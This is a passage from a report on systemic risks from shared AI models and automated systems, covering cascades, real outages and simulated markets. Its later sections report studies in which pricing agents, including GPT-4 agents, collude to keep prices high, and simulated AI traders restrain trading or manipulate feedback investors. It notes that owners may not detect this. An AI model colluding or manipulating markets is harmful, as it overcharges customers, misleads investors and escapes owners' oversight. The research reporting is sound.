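For a fleet of agents on one model, they measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose the shared model has a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, a failure costs $1,000 per agent, and unrelated mistakes cost an average of $10 per agent. In a very large fleet the unrelated mistakes average out, but the shared failure does not. Since it occupies half of the worst 1% of years, the average cost per agent in those years is

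$1,000 × 0.005 / 0.01 + $10 = $510.

This is the minimum, and adding more agents on the same model cannot lower it. Without the shared failure, it would be $10.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. Whether that lowers the floor depends on how many models replace it and how independently they fail. If their failures are fully independent, with the same chance and cost per agent as before, the figures are:

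| Models, each with an equal share of agents | Chance that at least one fails in a year | Cost of one failure, averaged over all agents | Average cost per agent in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | $1,000 | $510 |
| 2 | 1.0% | $500 | $510 |
| 10 | 4.9% | $100 | $121 |

Using two models instead of one halves the damage from a single failure but doubles how often failures happen, so by this measure nothing improves. Using ten reduces the risk a great deal. But if all ten share a weakness, the risk from that weakness remains, and the measurements of language models suggest that this risk could be large.

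### Whether only prevention works

For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee go further and claim that no amount of detection and repair can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They say that requires either prevention, which means making the dangerous action impossible for the agent, or, in a fleet, reducing the share of agents exposed to the same failure.

For a single agent, if an irreversible event costs at least $50,000 and has a probability of about 0.6%, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at least $50,000 × 0.006 / 0.01, or $30,000. If the owner will accept an average loss of no more than $2,500 in those cases, the risk is far too high even with perfect control of all other harms.

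Nagaraj and Lee state that their conclusion assumes review cannot intercept the irreversible action. If reviewers block a proportion *q* of such actions, the $30,000 is multiplied by 1 − *q*. At 95% it falls to $1,500, which is under the owner's limit, and the theorem no longer shows that prevention is necessary. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the assumption has to be defended for each system. It fits an agent that can delete a hospital's records in one second, but not a lending agent whose cancellations the bank holds for a day.

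Without that assumption, the remaining claim is close to a definition, since no later repair can undo irreversible harm. The result that a fleet's risk has a floor is more robust, because it requires only a failure that strikes many agents together. But Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration, and they call estimating the real ones the central open problem. Their theorems show that a floor exists under certain conditions, but not whether it is high enough to worry about in any actual market.

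### Shared selling rules

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, disputes part of Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion using a simulation of automated wealth management. Each simulated client has an agent that forms a view of 20 large American stocks and trades on it. The views come from a handful of model providers and partly agree. If the providers' market shares match those of today's consumer chatbots, where one provider has about 80% of use, the views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Ten providers with equal market shares would raise this number to only about three.

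Separate automatic rules then limit each client's risk. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of more than 15%. Kohli found that when agents managed 5% of the market, their own trading pushed it down 1.4% over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones had no detectable effect on that figure. A shared view that one company will do better than another mostly moves money between shares rather than out of the market, whereas the risk rules trigger sales of everything at once. Giving clients different thresholds cut the market-wide fall by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days cut it by 24%. Combining the two with a limit on trading in stressed markets cut it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

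The crash of October 1987 is a precedent that did not involve AI. Kohli notes that before it, investors had placed between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under formulas that triggered sales as prices fell. Such a rule is sensible for one client who wants to limit losses, but it becomes dangerous when many clients follow it together.

Model diversity mattered much more in another of Kohli's experiments, in which one provider's agents received false bad news. The market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% however the agents were divided among providers. So diversity among providers protects against a fault at one of them, which is the case that most concerns Nagaraj and Lee, but it does little against bad data that everyone uses or a rule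 that everyone follows.

Kohli is an independent researcher who wrote the paper alone, and the results come entirely from simulation. The model covers only 20 large American companies and leaves out traders who might profit by betting against the agents. More importantly, its agents follow fixed formulas, and the selling rule is separate from the model that forms their views. If a language model decided when a client should sell everything, the shared model would also be the shared selling rule, and diversity among models might matter much more for market-wide selling.

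### The case for one well-tested model

Diversity can lead to more mistakes if the alternatives are worse. A hundred banks that each build their own lending model will probably build some bad ones. A single shared model can get far more testing, and its developer can correct a fault for everyone at once, though a faulty update can also reach everyone at once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't reliably identify which one, and models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

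Suppose the shared model fails on 0.1% of days, while separate models at the 100 banks would each fail independently on 1%. Sharing reduces the average number of failing banks from 1 to 0.1 per day. If total harm is proportional to the number of banks that fail, the shared model causes a tenth as much harm on average. But if harm grows with the square of that number, because failures on the same day make one another worse, average daily harm is 0.001 × 100² = 10 with the shared model and about 2 with separate ones. The shared model then causes about five times as much harm.

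The harm done by a spelling corrector is roughly proportional to the number of mistakes it makes, so firms lose little by all using the best one. Shared mistakes do more harm in lending. A sound business that one bank wrongly refuses can apply to another, but it will be refused again if that bank's model makes the same mistake.

If harm grows as the square of the number of banks affected at once, the shared model would have to fail about fifty times less often than each separate model, or roughly once in 5,000 days, to do no more harm overall. The banks would need about 15,000 days of use without a failure, or 41 years, to be 95% confident from daily use alone that it was that reliable. Testing before release could shorten the wait, but only to the extent that the tests resemble the conditions in which the model would fail.

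## How one failure sets off others

In a cascade, one failure or decision triggers others, so that total harm exceeds the first error. This differs from the failures a shared model can cause, where a hundred banks fail on the same day even if they never deal with one another. If the bank's lending agent cancels a sound builder's credit, the builder may not be able to pay its suppliers, and one of them may then miss its own payroll. The argument's fourth premise is that links between systems enlarge errors in this way. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage of the EU's AI Act that lists the risk of a "chain reaction" affecting a whole city or field of activity.

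### The branching ratio

The size of a cascade depends on the branching ratio, *b*. If a failed business owes money to ten suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of failing as a result, it directly causes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 further failures on average, so *b* is 0.5. Those failures cause *b*² more on average, then *b*³, and so on. For *b* below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1/(1 − *b*).

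There is also a shorter way to derive the formula. Let *T* be the expected total number of failures. The first failure counts as one and causes *b* more on average, each of which starts a cascade with the same expected total. So *T* = 1 + *bT*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − *b*).

In the example at the start, ten of the lending agent's mistakes got past every safeguard each day. If each of them ruined one business, the results would be:

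| Chance that each supplier fails | *b* | Expected failures from one | Expected failures from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 9.9% | 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 |

A bank would struggle to detect a rise from 9% to 9.9% in its own data, yet it multiplies the damage by ten.

At *b* = 1 each failure replaces itself on average, and the sum has no finite value. Above 1, failures can multiply until there is little left to fail or somebody intervenes, though many cascades still die out by chance. Suppose each failure causes two more with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, so that *b* is 1.2. The chance *q* that the cascade dies out satisfies *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², because either the first failure causes no others or both of the cascades it starts die out. This chance is two-thirds. The cascades from three separate failures would therefore all die out about 30% of the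 time, and the owner might conclude that the system was safe.

Tight links raise *b* because each failure reaches more firms. Thin reserves make each of those firms more likely to fail, and speed leaves less time to rescue them. Spare cash, separation between systems, and delay lower *b*. When *b* is close to 1, even a modest measure prevents many failures. If *b* is 0.99 and a day's delay lets the bank rescue half of the suppliers that would have failed, *b* falls to 0.495 and the expected total number of failures drops from 100 to about 2.

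More links don't always mean more failures, though. A supplier with fifty customers can more easily survive the loss of one than a supplier with two can. The formula also assumes that *b* stays the same throughout the cascade, but in real systems it often rises as reserves run out.

### Perrow and the reliability reply

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators couldn't understand. Such systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see, so people can't foresee how small faults will combine. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows quickly from another with little slack,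 so the combined faults can spread before people understand them.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. He doubted that more safety devices would prevent them, since each device adds interactions of its own. He also thought that these systems need to be managed in contradictory ways. People on the spot need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but everyone also needs to follow fixed procedures at once because it is tightly coupled.

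A group at Berkeley including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied by pointing to organisations that seemed to manage both. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and found far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory implied. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to report small mistakes. In an emergency, authority also passed to whoever knew most, so even a junior sailor could halt landings on a carrier.

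The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, some of which began in the safety systems themselves, and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's view. But none of them led to an accidental nuclear war, which gives the Berkeley group's view some support. Neither theory predicts how often accidents will happen. The Berkeley findings also come from organisations whose staff knew their equipment thoroughly and could usually stop it in time, and the owner of a very capable AI system may not meet either condition.

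### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The index then regained most of the loss. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, released the official report on the crash that September.

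Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 pm an investment firm began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. It had 75,000 contracts to sell. Its program set orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

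High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first and then began to sell. Soon they were largely trading with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This inflated the trading volume, which made the original program sell faster, because its rule tied sales to volume as if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers.

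The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes widespread disruption across trading venues within minutes. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply, and other firms chose to withdraw. With few buyers left, some shares sold at prices that the regulators' summary, reproduced in Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, calls "absurd". Shares in a few large companies sold for a penny.

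At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in E-mini futures for five seconds, adding a delay to a process that had none. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price began to climb. But the safeguard covered only the futures, and some shares kept falling for several minutes. Most prices were close to their earlier levels by 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at prices furthest from those levels.

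People still disagree about what caused the crash. The official report treats the large sale as a leading cause, although Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit". The exchange objected that the sale was a small part of the market's volume. The firm that made the sale also kept selling until 2:51, about six minutes after the recovery began, so its selling alone can't explain the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash remains unclear.

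Economists have tried to estimate *b* for the same market, as the number of further price changes that each price change triggers. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, found that it rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 after 2007, as trading became automated. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, used different methods on the same contract and found a value close to 1 throughout. By the formula above, the first study's figures mean that one price change led to a total of about 1.4 in 1998 and at least 3.3 after 2007, while a value close to 1 puts no clear upper limit on the total. The estimates disagree even though few markets have better records, so owners of less closely recorded systems should not expect to know their branching ratio precisely.

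The trading programs followed fixed rules and were not AI in today's sense. A more capable program might have detected that share prices of a penny made no sense and bought, which would have slowed the fall. It might equally have detected the danger before its rivals and sold first. The crash shows that sensible rules can do harm in combination, and making each program more intelligent would not necessarily have prevented that harm.

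### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of one of its programs interfered with each other and disabled DynamoDB, a database that AWS's customers and many of its other services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how.

Other programs find DynamoDB through the DNS, the internet's address book. At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for which servers the address should point to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect, so that the system can carry on if one copy fails. That night, events ran in this order:

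1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them and began to delete the old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which by then was the one in use.

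This left DynamoDB's address blank and the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes. They had restored the address by 2:25 am, a little over two and a half hours after the trouble began, but the disruption lasted nearly twelve more hours.

AWS's system for managing its physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes, and those checks depended on the DynamoDB database. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to re-establish contact with every server whose check-ins had lapsed, but there were so many that attempts expired before they could finish. Each failed attempt added another to the queue, a branching ratio of 1, so the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am its engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 it had caught up.

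New servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without working connections. An automatic health check repeatedly wrongly flagged working equipment as faulty, removed it from service, and put it back when the next check succeeded. This strained the health check, which led to more removals. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am, and the lost capacity returned.

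The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them. But the regions were not fully separate. For about an hour and a half, some customers worldwide could not log in to Redshift, another AWS database, because it looked up their user groups through a service in Virginia.

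Most of the outage fits Perrow's account, since AWS ran three Enactors to make the system safer and the fault arose from having more than one. The recovery fits the Berkeley view better, because engineers who knew the system improvised a way to restore it. AWS then disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them, and planned limits on how much equipment a health check could remove from service.

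AWS's account describes ordinary automation and doesn't mention AI. A capable AI agent could probably have found the blank address in less than 50 minutes. It might still have made the original mistake, because the first Enactor's check was correct when it ran. Preventing that mistake requires checking again at the moment of acting, which a simple program can do as well as a superintelligence.

### The outages of November 2026

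Within a week in November 2026, failures struck Microsoft, American air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The organisations reported separate technical faults. By their accounts, some failures spread much further than others.

Microsoft's outage was a cascade in the strict sense. In July the company had begun installing a fix on the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, including its email service. The fix contained a defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines, while the defect is worse on newer ones. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), some capacity was out of service on 12 November while traffic from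 the company's Teams app had moved onto the same gateway and North American use was at its daily peak. None of these conditions would normally have caused trouble.

When a server failed, Microsoft's software sent its users to the remaining ones. This normally protects the service, but here it made more servers fail, and in less than two hours over 80% of the servers had stopped responding. With the same traffic, the remaining fifth would have had to carry five times their usual load. Each failure left less spare capacity, so the branching ratio rose as the cascade went on. Barriers that should have confined the problem to one part of the gateway also failed. At first, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Engineers finally took groups of servers out of service, removed the July change, and restarted the servers before letting users back in.

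The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted most flights in the United States. A technician for its contractor L3Harris had been installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and did not know that the fibre-optic line had a fault. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, as telling Congress that the technician "ultimately forced it through". L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Connection attempts flooded the network at a rate of 1,000 every four to five seconds and made radio and radar unreliable at 17 of the country's 22 main control centres. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the flood stopped after L3Harris blocked two sites and the FAA disabled a broadcasting function on the routers responsible and about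 60 similar ones.

L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, according to Newsday's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Those upgrades could not reveal a fault that occurred only when a particular router, a damaged line and an older backup line were present together. Air traffic control was also one of the Berkeley group's model organisations, and the group would have praised the FAA for accepting thousands of cancelled flights rather than letting aircraft take off under unreliable radar.

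A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions on 16 November until the evening. Customers of other banks noticed mainly when their payments involved Chase. Chase told reporters that this was "not a systemic issue", according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. International Business Times UK's *US Bank Outages* adds that the other banks that commented said the fault had not directly affected their systems. Delays passed from bank to bank, but there is no sign that one bank's failure brought down another's systems, so *b* was close to zero for failures.

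Six failures in a week looked suspicious to some experts. T. J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Whether he is right depends on how often such failures normally happen. If outages of this size occur at random and average one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is about 1 in 1,700. If they average two a week, the chance is about 1 in 60, so one such week a year would not be surprising. Reporters also look harder for outages after a big one.

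Hurried repair work is the leading candidate for a common cause. AI models now find security flaws much faster than people did, and attackers have similar models, so companies rush to install fixes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage at a given company, 170 fixes a month would cause one about every five years, while 1,400 a month would cause one about every seven months.

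According to Stanciuc, bank executives and the NSA gave Congress this explanation in private. The report relies on three unnamed people who spoke to another newspaper, and Stanciuc's outlet had not verified it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave better evidence when he said publicly that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not restart properly after urgent fixes to the programming language PHP. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports his remarks and Microsoft's statement that AI agents did not cause its outage. The transportation secretary also denied that the FAA's new AI tool had played any part.

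Rushed repairs explain the NSA case well and the others less well. Microsoft's defect dated from July, before the PHP alert, and the company hasn't explained what the original fix was for. The FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper line that was due to close. If rushed repairs did contribute to several of the outages, they would be a common cause, as a shared model would be, and the outages would not have formed a single cascade. AI would then have contributed by helping to find flaws faster than people could safely fix them, without making any bad decision itself. More capable systems could widen that gap, or close it if they become as good at testing repairs as they are at finding flaws.

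### Errors that pass between AI agents

None of these cascades ran through AI agents, but companies increasingly connect agents so that one works on another's results. If an agent sends each result to three others, and each of them catches a wrong one with probability *c*, then each error causes an average of *b* = 3(1 − *c*) new ones. This is below 1 only if the agents catch more than two-thirds of the errors they receive. If they catch 70%, one error leads to an average of ten in total, counting the first. If they catch 60%, *b* is 1.2 and errors can multiply without limit.

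Experiments suggest that the harm from an agent's mistakes depends a good deal on how the agents are arranged. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2025) deliberately introduced mistakes into agents' work on tasks such as writing code and translating. When one agent supervised two others that could discuss their work, performance fell by 5.5%. In the other two arrangements, a chain and a group of equals, it fell by 10.5% and 23.7%. Adding an agent to inspect and correct messages, or letting agents challenge one another, recovered much of the loss.

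Another study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with teams across 180 configurations. By its measure, teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The first figure is weaker evidence of cascades than it seems, because the independent agents did not communicate and so could not mislead one another. Their errors reached the final answer because nobody caught them. Coordinated teams did much better than single agents on work they could divide up, but every kind of team did worse than single agents on tasks where each step depended on the one before.

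Both studies used short laboratory tasks and models that newer ones have since surpassed, and neither measured a branching ratio. Research on larger networks is less advanced. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) relies on imagined scenarios, such as trading agents in an electricity market that follow one another and make prices unstable.

More capable agents should catch more errors, which lowers *b*, the average number of further errors each error causes. But owners who trust their agents more are also likely to connect them to more systems. If each result goes to three other agents, *b* is 0.9 when agents catch 70% of errors and 0.15 when they catch 95%. If each result goes to twenty, *b* is 1 even when agents catch 95%.

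That calculation assumes that agents miss different errors. If they all run on the same model and miss the same 5% of errors, the first agent to receive any of the other 95% stops it. The 5% get past every agent they reach, so their branching ratio is twenty.

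## What happens when automated systems adapt to one another

A cascade starts with a failure, but automated systems can also produce a result nobody wanted when each works as its owner intended. In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, to buy. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91.

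Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the page for days and worked out what was happening. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's. Some hours later, the rival's program set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of about 27%. If the price began at $100, the number of rounds needed to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 was

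ln(236,986.56) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.376 / 0.2378 ≈ 52.

At one round a day, that takes less than eight weeks.

Each rule made sense on its own. The first seller presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a few cents. Eisen guesses that the second seller didn't have a copy and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge more. Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule would have produced a stable price. Prices spiralled because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If the second seller had added less than 0.17%, prices would have drifted down instead. On 19 April the first seller's price fell to $106.23, probably because somebody had noticed.

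Anyone who saw both programs' rules could have predicted the spiral, and a price cap in either program would have ended it. Predicting how programs will interact is much harder when they work out their own rules.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Q-learning is a simple way for a program to learn from experience. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and action, such as charging $1.60 after both sellers charged $1.90. Each entry estimates the profit that the action will eventually bring. After acting, the program updates the entry:

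new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × (profit now + *d* × best estimate for the next situation).

Here *w* is the weight on new experience and *d* is the value of future profit relative to present profit. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but early on it also tries others at random.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices for simulated competing sellers. The programs could communicate only through their prices, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. They learned to set prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other responded by lowering its own, a punishment that faded over several periods. Economists call such outcomes algorithmic collusion, though the sellers never make an agreement.

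Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, reuse the same simulated market, and its demand formula shows why the punishment works. With 100 potential customers and a cost of $1 per item, the approximate profits per period are:

| What the sellers do | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
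| Both charge the price that maximises their joint profit | $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

If A undercuts once and both then compete for a single period, A makes $41 + $22 = $63, compared with $68 for leaving its price alone. A program that has learned that undercutting leads to this punishment will therefore keep its price high. Customers pay about 30% more than they would under competition, and about 73 of the 100 buy something, down from 94.

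### Objections and field evidence

Critics doubted that any of this would happen outside a simulation, because the programs needed long and costly training and a cleverer competitor could easily exploit them. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, partly answers the objection about training time with a newer kind of learning algorithm, which can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. That would take 137 years for a shop that changes its price once a day, but five weeks for one that changes it every minute. In 36% of Frick's simulations, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a competitor could still have gained by undercutting.

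Collusion is also far from universal among learning programs. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning methods in every combination, in a market where products were identical and the cheaper seller won every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended at or near competitive prices. This doesn't conflict with Calvano's result, because the seven methods didn't include Q-learning and the market was different. Together, the two results suggest that the outcome depends on the learning method and on how closely the products compete.

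The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that stations' profit margins rose after they adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only when both had adopted it. One would expect this if the software weakened competition, because a station without competitors has nobody to coordinate with. But Assad and colleagues had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing. They also couldn't observe how the software set prices.

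Fish and colleagues also cite a study finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence, because firms with growing markups may have been more likely to buy the software.

An owner might never discover that its agent was colluding, because collusion looks like good business performance. Suppose the lending agents at several banks drift towards interest rates two percentage points above the competitive level. Each bank sees healthy profits and no broken rules. To notice the problem, a bank would need to know what rates would have been without the coordination, which its own records don't show. A bank that did find out might prefer to leave the rates as they were, and it would then be knowingly accepting the harm.

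### Language models as sellers and buyers

The objection about training time largely doesn't apply to language models, because a seller can use one straight away. Fish and colleagues had two agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Before each decision, an agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. The researchers instructed each agent in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that the competitor was also a computer program.

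Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, both of which most owners would think harmless, and prices ended above the competitive level with each. When they told the agent to avoid actions that undermined profitability, total profits came close to what a monopolist could have earned. When they told it instead that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower than with the first version.

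To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars can therefore raise prices, but it is probably only part of the explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans explicitly mentioned price wars.

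Bichler and colleagues found that how an owner connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model's instructions. When agents saw the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period, they kept prices high even when the products were identical. When they saw only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices every 25 periods, prices fell towards the competitive level. In some markets where the agents had different set-ups, one kept its price high while the other charged a little less and took the customers, and both prices stayed above cost. A regulator who read only the instructions would miss these differences.

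Agents can also reduce competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents decided how much of several goods to supply, and they divided the market between them.

Buyers may use agents too. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask the businesses' agents for offers, sometimes negotiate, and pay. Leading models came close to the best possible outcome when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse in larger markets. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. If that bias persisted in a real market, sellers would have good reason to make their agents faster rather than improve their offers. Customers would then get worse deals, even though they had asked their agents for good ones and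 no seller had intended to make its offers worse.

### AI traders that hold back

Traders can also gain by competing less. Suppose a share is worth $12 more than its market price, only two traders know this, and each share that either of them buys raises the price by $1. For simplicity, suppose both pay the final price. If each buys four shares, the price rises by $8 and each makes 4 × $4 = $16. If each buys three, the price rises by $6 and each makes 3 × $6 = $18. But if one buys four and the other buys three, the first makes 4 × $5 = $20 and the second makes 3 × $5 = $15. Without some threat of punishment, both will therefore buy four. If both buy three, the price moves only half of the way to the share's true value instead of two-thirds, so everybody else has a less accurate measure of what the share is worth.

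*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether Q-learning programs would learn to restrain their trading. The simulated market has a few traders with private information about an asset's value, a market maker who sets prices, long-term investors who pay little attention to news, and "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. The programs played the informed traders. In many of the simulations, they earned more than they would have by competing with one another, even though they did not communicate.

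*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that this happened when the market had little noise or a great deal of it, but not in between. With little noise, unusually heavy buying shows up in the price. The programs learned that if the price passed a certain level, the others would respond by trading aggressively, so they limited their own trading.

When there was a lot of noise, the trading programs traded cautiously because they had learned badly, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an aggressive trade earns $30 half of the time and loses $20 the other half, for an average gain of $5, while a cautious trade always earns $3. If a program's first aggressive trade loses $20, the program may rate aggressive trades so low that it never tries one again. A single program with this bias would earn less because of it, but if all the informed traders have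 it, they stop competing with one another and may all earn more.

In both cases prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price. Goldstein points out that regulators investigating collusion usually look for communication or intent, and these programs colluded without either.

### AI traders that plan

Q-learning of this kind only reacts to past results. In later work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the simulated traders a planning module, which anticipates how an action now will change the market later. Knowledge at Wharton's article *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes the result as a way for informed AI traders to manipulate "positive-feedback investors". These investors buy because prices have risen and sell because prices have fallen, much like the clients in Kohli's simulation,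 whose shared rules made them sell into a falling market.

Suppose good news makes a share worth $10 more. The manipulation then works like this:

1. The planning traders buy together and push the price up.
2. Positive-feedback investors see the rise and buy, which takes the price above what the share is worth.
3. The planning traders sell to them at the inflated price.
4. The price drops back towards the true value, and the investors who bought late lose money.

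How far the price moves depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. If every $1 rise attracts enough buying to add another 50 cents, an initial push of $10 raises the price by 10/(1 − 0.5) = $20 in total, by the same formula as for cascades. If every $1 rise adds another 90 cents, the total is $100. This is a simplification, but it fits the finding that the traders settled on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. The same strategy can also drive the price too low.

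Such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the price is far too high, each trader has an incentive to sell before the others do. And if one trader abandons the scheme so early that no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. The simulated traders overcame both obstacles with a series of price triggers, again without communicating.

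The result also depends on who else is in the market. The model includes arbitrageurs, who would normally bet against a price that was too high, but it limits how much they can do. It has only a few informed traders, all using similar learning methods. A real market has many more participants, and some would profit by spotting the pattern and selling early.

Nobody has shown that AI traders collude or create bubbles in this way in a real market. Goldstein explains that researchers can't rule it out either, because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. He argues that the simulations are still a credible guide to real markets because an AI agent, unlike a person in an experiment, doesn't know that it is in a laboratory. That removes one worry about experiments on people, but a more serious problem remains, because a program can behave identically in a simulation and in a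 real market and still get different results when it faces different competitors. Slides by Dou (2025) describe the earlier trading research more modestly as a "proof-of-concept experimental study".

Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained simulated traders on real hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Traders rewarded for manipulation produced the fewest periods of market stress, but theirs lasted the longest. Those rewarded for following the herd produced frequent, short ones. This small pilot shows how traders with these goals might behave, but not whether real traders have them.

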